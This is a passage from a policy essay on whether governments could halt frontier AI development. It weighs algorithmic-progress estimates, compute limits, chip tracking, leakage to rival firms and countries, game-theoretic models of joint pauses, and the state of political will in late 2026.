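At the training speed assumed earlier, a single H100 performs 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP in under three hours. If methods really improved 60-fold every year, no government could enforce a compute limit for long.

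The clusters that inspectors must find also shrink. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024 if efficiency tripled each year. At the same rate, the draft's 16-chip limit would fall below a single chip within three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

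### Why the estimates of g differ so much

The lowest figure in the table comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds the amount of data and the model size fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, but its results for different model families range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses 10 and puts 80% probability on a range from 2 to 50.

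*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) is the source of the figure of 60. Scher grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by test score and measured how quickly the lowest compute used in each group fell over time. The estimates ranged from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold improvement a year, with a weighted average of about 60 and a median of 16. Scher's best guess was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, so 60 is better read as one possible result than as a forecast.

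Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The estimate of 3 covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out post-training, which has since become a large source of improvement. Scher measured "catch-up", the falling cost of a capability that some developer has already reached. Catch-up can be quick because later developers can learn from the stronger model's outputs. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that 3 was too low but thought Scher's method overstated catch-up, partly because developers are more likely to have trained newer models for the tests.

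Both kinds of progress matter for a halt. Catch-up progress determines how soon a legal training run could reproduce the best models that existed when the halt began. Progress beyond those models would probably be slower, because developers would have no stronger model to copy.

The data are also poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers fit trends to a few models. Scher points out that the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relies on twelve models from three families. Ho suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data.

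The most hopeful explanation for advocates of a compute limit is that many algorithmic improvements work well only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, these improvements gave less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency. With others from the literature included, the total gain at small scale was still less than 100-fold.

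They traced most of the remaining gain to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as runs got larger. So part of the measured progress may have come from rising compute budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas.

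If that is right, capping compute would also slow improvement in methods, and g would fall during a halt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing, but adds that a long shortage might push researchers towards methods that suit small runs. The experiments are also very small, with Gundlach and colleagues extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP from runs of at most 10^18. A run at the draft's limit would be larger still, so it would keep whatever advantage known methods have at that scale and lose only the gains that need more compute.

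### Whether compute limits would soon be obsolete anyway

Some researchers conclude that a limit on compute would fail however early governments introduced it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving, and cites DeepSeek-V3 as a near-frontier model built under hardware constraints. The example is weaker evidence against the MIRI draft than against export controls, because DeepSeek-R1, built from V3, used about four times the draft's compute limit.

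A greater concern is that researchers can develop many new methods on clusters below the draft's limit of 16 H100s. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. About half would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than a day on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. Scher and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability seven-fold.

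These figures may understate the compute that innovation requires. They count only published experiments, not failures, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. The compute used to develop new methods was also more than doubling each year. But researchers with few chips would learn to use them more carefully. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

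Heavier use of inference is a separate problem, because a limit on training does not cover it. A "reasoning" model works through a question at length before answering, so its developer can make it more capable after training by having it do more inference. Barnett replies that if dangerous capability requires a lot of inference, it will require large clusters, where inspectors will already be present. That helps, but the inspectors would then have the harder job of checking what each model was working on.

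Scher and colleagues concede that their plan relies heavily on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute. They expect it to work if governments adopt it soon, but say the technical situation could worsen if governments wait.

### Restricting research, and what it costs

MIRI's draft agreement restricts research to counter erosion. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for such restrictions: methods are steadily improving, a sudden jump like the transformer is possible, and a different approach to AI might need little compute from the start. A sudden jump might weaken the agreement without warning, whereas steady progress would give some.

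*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways countries could check that others were keeping to such rules. The cheapest include the interviews and whistleblower protections already in the draft. Under others, researchers at former AI developers might work in secure rooms without their own phones, use computers that record what they do, and submit their plans and papers for approval. The list also includes lie detectors and sting operations.

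One of the more useful ideas is to have inspectors, or their software, review the code for every training run on monitored chips. A secret team might invent a better method on a small hidden cluster, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of it. Checking the code for unfamiliar methods would expose the team or keep the method off large monitored clusters.

Restrictions would not have to catch everyone, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would avoid an illegal field. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Suppose it fell to 10% and the exponent in the formula slowed in proportion, so that a year's progress took ten years. The times in the last column of the table would then be ten times as long, or 57 years at g = 3 and 15 years even at g = 60. Assuming a proportional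 slowdown is generous, because the remaining researchers would include the most determined, and perhaps some working secretly for governments.

AI systems that can do research could undo much of this benefit. A secret project has so far needed both chips and rare experts, and a state would find it hard to hide the recruitment of top scientists. Once AI can do the experts' work, the project needs only chips. For this reason, Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but it works only on chips that inspectors have found.

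The harms go beyond slower progress. Scher warns that officials could misuse these powers for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate science, and that even well-meaning officials could damage work outside the ban. The American legal precedents are not reassuring. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. No court has settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided the question. Until 1996, the United States also used arms-export rules to hold back the private use of cryptography.

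A research ban would also restrict alignment researchers, whom a halt is meant to help. They train and modify models too, and it may be hard to write a rule that stops work on making AI more capable without stopping some of theirs. The draft's category of supervised research might help, but officials would have to judge the likely results of each project in advance.

The case for restrictions is strongest for a halt lasting many years, because small improvements have time to accumulate. Restrictions would add little to a pause of a few months, and a government could reasonably leave them out. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify compliance.

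### Whether the window is still open

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, predict a model's abilities before training it, or test whether a model could start a runaway process of AI research. Because governments might learn that they had passed such a point only afterwards, Barnett concludes that they should act early.

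The admission is a good reason not to wait for a clear signal, since the signal may come too late or not at all. But it is an equally good reason to doubt that there is still time, because a point of no return that nobody can see may already have passed. A government may therefore ask why it should pay for a halt capacity that might never work.

If there is an even chance that the option to halt is already gone, every preparatory step is worth half as much as it would otherwise be. A step that imposes little burden may still be worth taking. The argument is much weaker as a reason for steps that impose a heavy burden, such as banning research, for which a government would want better evidence that the rest of the system could still work.

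Barnett's plan would let people run existing models freely because Barnett judges that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. But the definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that can substantially help to build dangerous ones, and Anthropic's November disclosure about automated AI research leaves open whether one already exists. If one does, a halt would have to cover some inference from its first day. That would still be feasible while the weights stayed inside a few companies with known data centres, but much less so after a leak.

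The phrase "closing window" is therefore slightly misleading. Barnett distinguishes developments that would make restraint more expensive or intrusive from those that would make it impossible, and there is much better evidence for the first. Governments could also make the claim easier to test. They can count chips and measure the smallest cluster that reproduces a given model. If they published the levels at which they would no longer trust a halt, critics could not keep warning every year that the window was about to close, and officials could not keep postponing a decision.

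### What to build first

Barnett recommends five preparatory steps, none of which would stop anyone from training a model.

- **Track existing chips.** Governments would look for stockpiles, enforce export controls, and require new chips to report their location in order to work. They would also steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large, visible data centres. This preserves the ability to find the chips and bring them under control.
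- **Keep the supply chain narrow.** Controls on the export of chip-making equipment would keep production in a few factories, so that monitors could follow each new chip from the start.
- **Develop chip monitoring.** Governments would fund or require tools that can tell training from inference and withstand attacks by a capable state. This preserves the use of existing AI during a halt, since the alternative is to switch the chips off.
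- **Track AI capabilities.** Developers would have to report capabilities, incidents and hardware, and governments would protect whistleblowers and perhaps place inspectors inside companies. This preserves the chance to act before AI can automate its own research.
- **Start talking.** The United States and China could exchange information about their data centres and their most capable systems. This preserves the minimum of trust that mutual inspections need.

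Barnett describes the drawbacks of these steps as relatively small, which is true compared with a halt, but some steps have larger drawbacks than others. Reporting rules and talks have only minor ones. Discouraging small buyers from owning chips would make universities and start-ups more dependent on the largest cloud companies, and chips that stop working when their location can't be verified would give someone a way to disable them.

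Better monitoring might also let a halt last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. As computing power grows, a country that secretly restarts can overtake the other sooner. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it restarted two years later. As the other side's time to respond shrinks, it needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

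With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible. Even 32 months is well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan, which Gan uses as a test case. The agreement in the MIRI draft would last longer if its council used its power to cap chip production, because computing power would grow more slowly.

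Barnett's grades of reversibility suggest which work should come first. A government that refuses to negotiate now can start next year, but it can't easily add a location sensor to a chip it has already lost track of. Chip tracking and secure monitoring should therefore come early, especially as engineers may need years to make the monitoring hold up against a determined state.

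## Whether a halt would only move development elsewhere

Even if governments built the capacity to halt AI development in time, a common objection is that a halt would only move the work elsewhere. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that the US and China stop training new models together. The opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter grants that there are good reasons to worry that China might refuse a joint pause or secretly cheat, but can't get the opponent to discuss them.

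The two sides keep arguing about different things because "elsewhere" can mean a rival company, a rival country, or chips that nobody is monitoring. A pause by one developer fails if development moves to rival companies, but a national law could prevent most of that. The national law fails if development moves to rival countries, unless a treaty binds those countries too. Unmonitored chips threaten even a treaty that nearly every country has signed.

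### Rival companies

The top American developers have only short leads over one another. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, describes Anthropic's apparent strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. The critic expects that lead to be less than a month. This is one critic's judgment, but it is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it dropped its promise to pause because less careful rivals would set the pace.

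If a company with a one-month lead stopped all development for three months, it would restart about two months behind. Its pause would hardly delay the arrival of dangerous AI, because its competitors would build it only about a month later than the company would have.

Work can also move within a company. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, while other research continues. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer, but still far short of six weeks.

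A national law could bind every developer in the country. In the United States, it would also cover most of the known hardware, because five American companies own it. Developers abroad would remain the problem.

### Rival countries

Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would take around six months to reach the point where US developers stopped. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up to where they stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer anyone would then need to reach superintelligence.

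These estimates date from November 2025. The best recent evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading ones are Chinese, so their lag behind proprietary models is a rough guide to China's lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match earlier scores by proprietary ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses Epoch AI's general index of capabilities and METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only cyber capabilities.

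| Comparison | Lag behind the proprietary frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China), December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States), December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open models on Epoch AI's general index | About 4 months on average | Mozilla |
| Open models by length of task | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Best open model (GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai) on cyber tests | 6–7 months | Barry |

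MIRI's figure of six months therefore still looks reasonable, though perhaps a little long for general ability. The cyber figure may be more relevant to a halt, because it concerns a capability that governments worry about.

None of these measurements is very reliable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years by one fixed set of benchmarks, since every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. The comparisons also leave out any models that developers have not released.

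Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but I would not put much weight on that extrapolation.

Open developers have made some of their progress by learning from stronger models, and they have less to learn as they get closer.

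An American pause would probably slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from, and worse models and algorithms to steal. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is much shorter than that.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

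Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how fast a follower would catch up. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a, while diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, δ:

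follower's monthly progress = a + δ × gap

Suppose the gap is six units and the follower gains one unit a month, about 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. It appears to be six months behind. If the leader halts, however, the gap starts to shrink and diffusion shrinks with it. By the time three units remain, diffusion supplies only 0.4 a month, and the last stretch depends almost entirely on the follower's own research. Catching up takes about 12 months, twice as long as the lead suggested:

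catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the halt. In this example, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.13.

Gan took the catch-up time of roughly 12 months from a proposal by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating it from data. The project had also proposed a lead of four to eight months, and Gan worked out how much diffusion the two figures imply. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months to close a six-month gap.

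The starting lead matters as much. If diffusion is equally important but the lead is only three months, as Raschka's figure for Kimi would suggest, catching up would take six months under the simple formula.

In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers this to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27%, but it can continue past 12 months without either country losing its position.

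These figures depend on the large and rather alarming assumption that the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from the other's project, perhaps by intervening against it. If the follower's project runs to completion instead, a pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

A leader that is overtaken can still win the race. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. In one of Gan's cases, the leader waits 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still finishes first, less than four months after restarting, because its stock of compute has kept growing. A temporary Chinese lead would matter most if China could use it before the United States caught up.

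### The dispute over unilateral pauses

In the autumn of 2026, safety advocates argued over whether careful developers should stop even if others did not. Alexander's essay *Against SURA* coined "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies that take the alignment problem seriously should stop, their employees should quit, and a country that shares their concern should restrict AI, whether or not others carry on. Alexander objects that the approach has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

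Alexander does not oppose stopping as such. In a later reply, quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. His fallback is what he calls Plan C. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it as four steps:

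1. Companies that care about alignment race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that a global pause is worth trying for but probably won't happen, so Plan C accounts for a large part of the chance that things go well. Telling careful companies to stop would give up much of that chance.

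Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander was attacking a strawman. Irving defends a conditional pause, in which a leading company would announce that it has stopped capability research and move the staff to alignment or products rather than dismissing them. It would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. The company can define the pause around its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition that suits every developer.

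A company could instead promise to pause if its rivals do. Irving argues that such a promise is not necessarily easier to obtain than an actual pause. To keep the promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

Irving's condition, that the pause lapses if rivals ignore it, limits how much ground a pausing company loses. In the simple example with a six-month lead, a one-month pause would use up about a sixth of the capability gap, and a three-month pause about two-fifths. A company with less than a month's lead would probably lose first place, but it could restart before falling far behind. However, rivals who know about the condition may wait for the pause to end, so it works best on those who already want to stop but are afraid to go first.

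Lifland recommends much the same approach for the United States. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a mutual pause would be best, and that much of the hope lies in what happens without one. But he disagrees about the effect of stopping. He thinks extreme versions of SURA might damage Plan C, but he tentatively expects reasonable versions to help it on balance. He also argues that employees who quit while raising the alarm get results, and that the different efforts complement each other. In his view, the world should prepare for both outcomes, but not every person or group has to.

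Vitalik's objection is mainly moral. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did, and that Plan C fails this test because every developer can believe that it is the good developer and must therefore win. He has only "medium confidence" in his argument.

Plan C also has a practical problem because it depends on the same lead that makes a unilateral pause difficult. If the careful companies are one month ahead when they reach the dangerous point, their final pause can last about a month. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree on a pause at all. Leakage therefore limits racing first and pausing later about as much as it limits pausing now.

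Timing could still favour one side of the dispute. A country that pauses early uses up a lead that might be more useful later, when its systems are more dangerous. In Gan's baseline, with an 18-month takeoff, the leader's pause does the most good at the very start. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the best time to begin is almost 15 months in. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so neither side can draw a general rule from the model.

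The leakage objection does rule out a long halt by one company or country acting alone. Even *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for people who already want slower AI, includes the game theory of why a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. On current evidence, a company acting alone might gain a few weeks, and the United States perhaps six months to a year, but MIRI wants several years of successful alignment research before anyone lifts a halt. A short conditional pause is less vulnerable to the objection because it aims to get others to stop, and whoever pauses loses relatively little if they refuse.

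### How long a joint pause could hold

When two countries pause together and both comply, neither gains on the other, but in Gan's model, growing compute makes a secret restart faster the longer the pause lasts. Compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A country that restarts at month 12 needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who take ten months to notice are too late.

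To see whether the countries would keep such an agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value for each country, in arbitrary units. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one restarts in secret and is not caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the country that waited gets 0.6. If it is caught in time, the race resumes and it gets 1.0.

If monitoring has a probability q of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. It stops being attractive once this falls to 2.5, the value of cooperating, at a q of about 32%. Monitoring must be more intense to reach 32% when there is less time to catch the cheat, and each country will accept a monitoring burden of at most 1.5, the difference in value between cooperating and racing.

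| Month of the pause | Time to catch up after a secret restart (months) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once the value in the last column drops below 1.0, which happens at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and verify it, cooperating becomes safer and worth slightly more, so the agreement can last to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. At that point, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so its end date sets the limit rather than the cost of monitoring.

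Gan chose most of these values for illustration, and writes that no evidence guides the ones for survival and strategic control. The dates move a lot when the inputs change:

- If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. It falls to the same month if compute doubles every three months instead of six.
- Gan fixes the leader's window at 12 months, meaning that the follower always has a year to answer a secret restart by the leader. If this window also shrinks as compute grows, the limit can fall to month 12.4.
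- A follower that has as much compute as the leader, and is still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, no agreement between the two is possible.

The last case is worrying because the Chinese models are so close. A three-month lead with a six-month catch-up time would also fall short of the 6.9 months that the agreement needs. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the requirement to about 3.4 months and make an agreement possible again, so for close rivals this cost could determine whether an agreement starts at all.

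The detection standard, a 32% chance of catching a cheat, is also lower than many governments would accept. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives about a 49% chance of catching cheating in time. A 90% chance would take about three and a half times as much monitoring.

Another assumption may make the model too pessimistic. Gan gives successful cheating a higher value than cooperation, partly by assuming a 20% chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone. This creates a prisoner's dilemma. If governments believed this chance was above 34%, and the other values were unchanged, cheating would be worth less than cooperating. The game would then be Carlsmith's stag hunt, and a country confident that its rival was holding back would have no reason to cheat.

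Greater danger does not always help an agreement hold. When Gan used the risks from the takeoff scenario itself, racing was so dangerous that the leader preferred to keep waiting even after catching a cheat. Its threat to restart was therefore not credible until about six months of safety research had made a race more survivable, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. How long a joint pause lasts may depend as much on what governments believe about the danger as on what inspectors can see.

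### Chips that nobody monitors

Even if the US and China agreed to a halt, development could continue in other countries or on hidden chips. Many countries can train models of some kind. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. But competing at the frontier takes a great many advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers.

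MIRI's estimate of a couple of years applies to an agreement enforced only in the United States and China. If the countries that host chip suppliers also joined, any country outside the agreement would have to manage with the chips it already had or build its own chip industry. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly every other country and to be strong enough to suppress any remaining development that posed a threat.

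The risk from hidden chips is harder to dismiss. The MIRI draft estimates that China has between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s. A million could match the training compute of Grok 4 in about two weeks, and 100,000 could do it in under five months.

The high and low ends of that estimate differ by 900,000 chips, which is more computing power than the largest data centre known in May 2026 had. If China joined an agreement and declared 300,000 smuggled chips, American officials could not tell from the estimate alone whether that was all of them.

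Owners would also have to keep the chips hidden while using them. A site with 100,000 H100s is well above the minimum size that satellites can detect. Using today's methods, a site just below that minimum, with around 10,000 H100s, would need three or four years to train a model that matches Grok 4, or a little over two if methods became three times as efficient every year. Inspectors and informants would have much longer to find it than under a national pause, when a foreign rival could work openly with all its chips.

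A halt cannot take back models that are already public. If a halt had begun in December 2026, people everywhere would have kept copies of models about three months behind the best proprietary ones.

Leakage is therefore a much weaker objection to an agreement that covers most of the world's chips. Some forbidden work would probably continue, but with far less hardware and much more slowly, so the halt would still delay superintelligence. Governments do not have to find every hidden chip, as long as they can find a dangerous project and respond before it catches up. They would have years to do so with a small hidden site, but might have only weeks if a major power had hidden several hundred thousand chips.

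## Whether governments would agree to a halt, and what it would cost

A halt that covered most of the world's chips would limit leakage, but only if governments adopted it, and opponents say they never will. Their strongest argument is that a fallback can't protect anyone unless it is adopted, however good its inspectors, so safety advocates should devote their limited money, talent and political goodwill to alignment, which a single company can improve without anyone else's permission.

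The expected benefit of a halt depends on how likely governments are to adopt it. In the illustrative numbers used earlier, alignment fails with a probability of 20% and an early halt works with a probability of 60%, so adopting the halt removes 12 percentage points of risk. If governments have only a 2% chance of adopting it, the expected benefit is 0.24 points. Alignment research that lowered the chance of failure from 20% to 19% would reduce risk by about four times as much.

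But the choice between the two should depend on how much each number would change with extra effort. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption from 2% to 10% would be worth 0.96 points, nearly as much as that alignment research. The objection therefore depends on showing that nobody can make a halt much more likely, which is harder than showing that one is unlikely today.

A halt is unlikely for now if the governments it depends on don't currently want one, and impossible if no realistic event or argument could change their minds or if they couldn't carry it out. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They expect that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

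The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in an essay that people in the field had dismissed slowing AI as impossible, or not worth trying, without thinking about it enough. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a set of notes on that essay, Matuschak highlights the contrast between people's huge ambition for building AI and their small ambition for slowing it.

### What governments said in autumn 2026

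On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This is stricter than MIRI's halt, which governments would lift once alignment researchers had earned enough confidence.

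In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, under a procedure that lets backbenchers briefly make the case for a new law. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

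Seventy people are roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, and bills of this kind seldom become law without the government's help. The campaign continued anyway, and *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) describes a Plaid Cymru MP's plan to press on 26 October for restrictions and an international agreement. The government may be undecided about strict rules rather than firmly opposed to them. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the government as struggling to agree on how far regulation should go and which risks it should address.

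The UN General Assembly opened in the same month. Aguirre's organisation reported that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. But 22 countries make up little more than a tenth of UN members, and a government can endorse human control without accepting any limit on training.

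President Trump used the same meeting to reject any international scheme to govern AI. This is the strongest evidence that a halt is unlikely now, because the MIRI agreement can't begin without the United States. It is much weaker evidence of what a later president would do, or what Trump would do after a disaster. Still, that same month, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) placed catastrophic AI risk at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's coming meeting, and the Center for American Progress urged them to use the meeting to gain the time needed for AI control. No slowdown deal had followed by 1 December, when Lifland was still urging the United States to try to negotiate one.

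China's position is less clear. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to an essay by Amodei. It also quotes President Xi Jinping as saying that AI will "always remain under human control", which could express a commitment or just confidence. In these remarks, neither man accepts a halt or rules one out.

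China has experience controlling its AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI rules as the most extensive in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models, and finds that they did not slow innovation dramatically. This is evidence that the Chinese state could enforce a halt at home if it wanted one. But Chinese officials may also conclude from this experience that they can manage AI without stopping it.

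### Voters and investors

American voters are more worried about AI than their president. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, quoted by josefely, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities in every party and age group chose "too fast".

People can agree that AI is moving too fast without supporting a treaty with China that puts foreign inspectors in American data centres. The MIRI plan would also do little about the reasons people give for wanting a slowdown, such as lost jobs, electricity use and inequality. Its halt would leave existing models running, so it would not undo the job losses they cause or switch off the data centres. The poll is therefore evidence against the claim that a halt is impossible, since a politician who proposed a slowdown would start with a sympathetic public, but it does not show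 that voters would support this particular one or pay for it.

Some safety advocates are wary of involving the public at all because they expect unpredictable results. Grace thinks involving the public is not very dangerous (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026).

A halt would threaten enormous investments. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so not all of it depends on AI improving. These five companies also own most of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track. Having so few companies to monitor would make a halt easier to enforce, but each would have a great deal to lose and plenty of money to spend on lobbying.

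Some of the investment would survive a halt, because data centres could keep earning money from existing models. The losses would fall mainly on spending that only better models could justify. Scher and colleagues accept that industry and financial markets would suffer.

Governments have accepted losses of this size before. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, or roughly $2.5 trillion, partly because governments closed businesses to slow a pandemic. The comparison is imperfect, because people could see the disease and expected the closures to end. It still suggests that governments could accept a $3 trillion loss from a halt if the danger looked real, though they are unlikely to while it looks hypothetical.

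### How quickly political will could change

The usual reply to the objection is that a visible disaster could change governments' positions. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which the danger becomes much more obvious, the US government "wakes up", and mainstream politicians can suddenly discuss a treaty with China. josefely's explainer on slowing AI also ends with a scenario that starts after a warning shot.

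In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Ten months later, fear of such a war led them and Britain to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the treaty allowed underground tests, so both sides could sign it without giving up the arms race, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing.

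The summer of 2026 seems to have followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Within about ten weeks of the July attack on Hugging Face, lawmakers had proposed bans in two countries and the UN had heard repeated calls for control, but the American and British governments still refused. The attack did limited harm, so we can infer little from it about how they would respond to something that killed people. A serious disaster could instead lead a government to take over the leading companies and race harder to keep the technology out of hostile hands.

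MIRI does not want to depend on a disaster, so its staged route begins with confidence-building and transparency, which involve smaller sacrifices, and adds stronger measures as political will grows. Scher and colleagues say this is closer to how countries have reached arms-control agreements.

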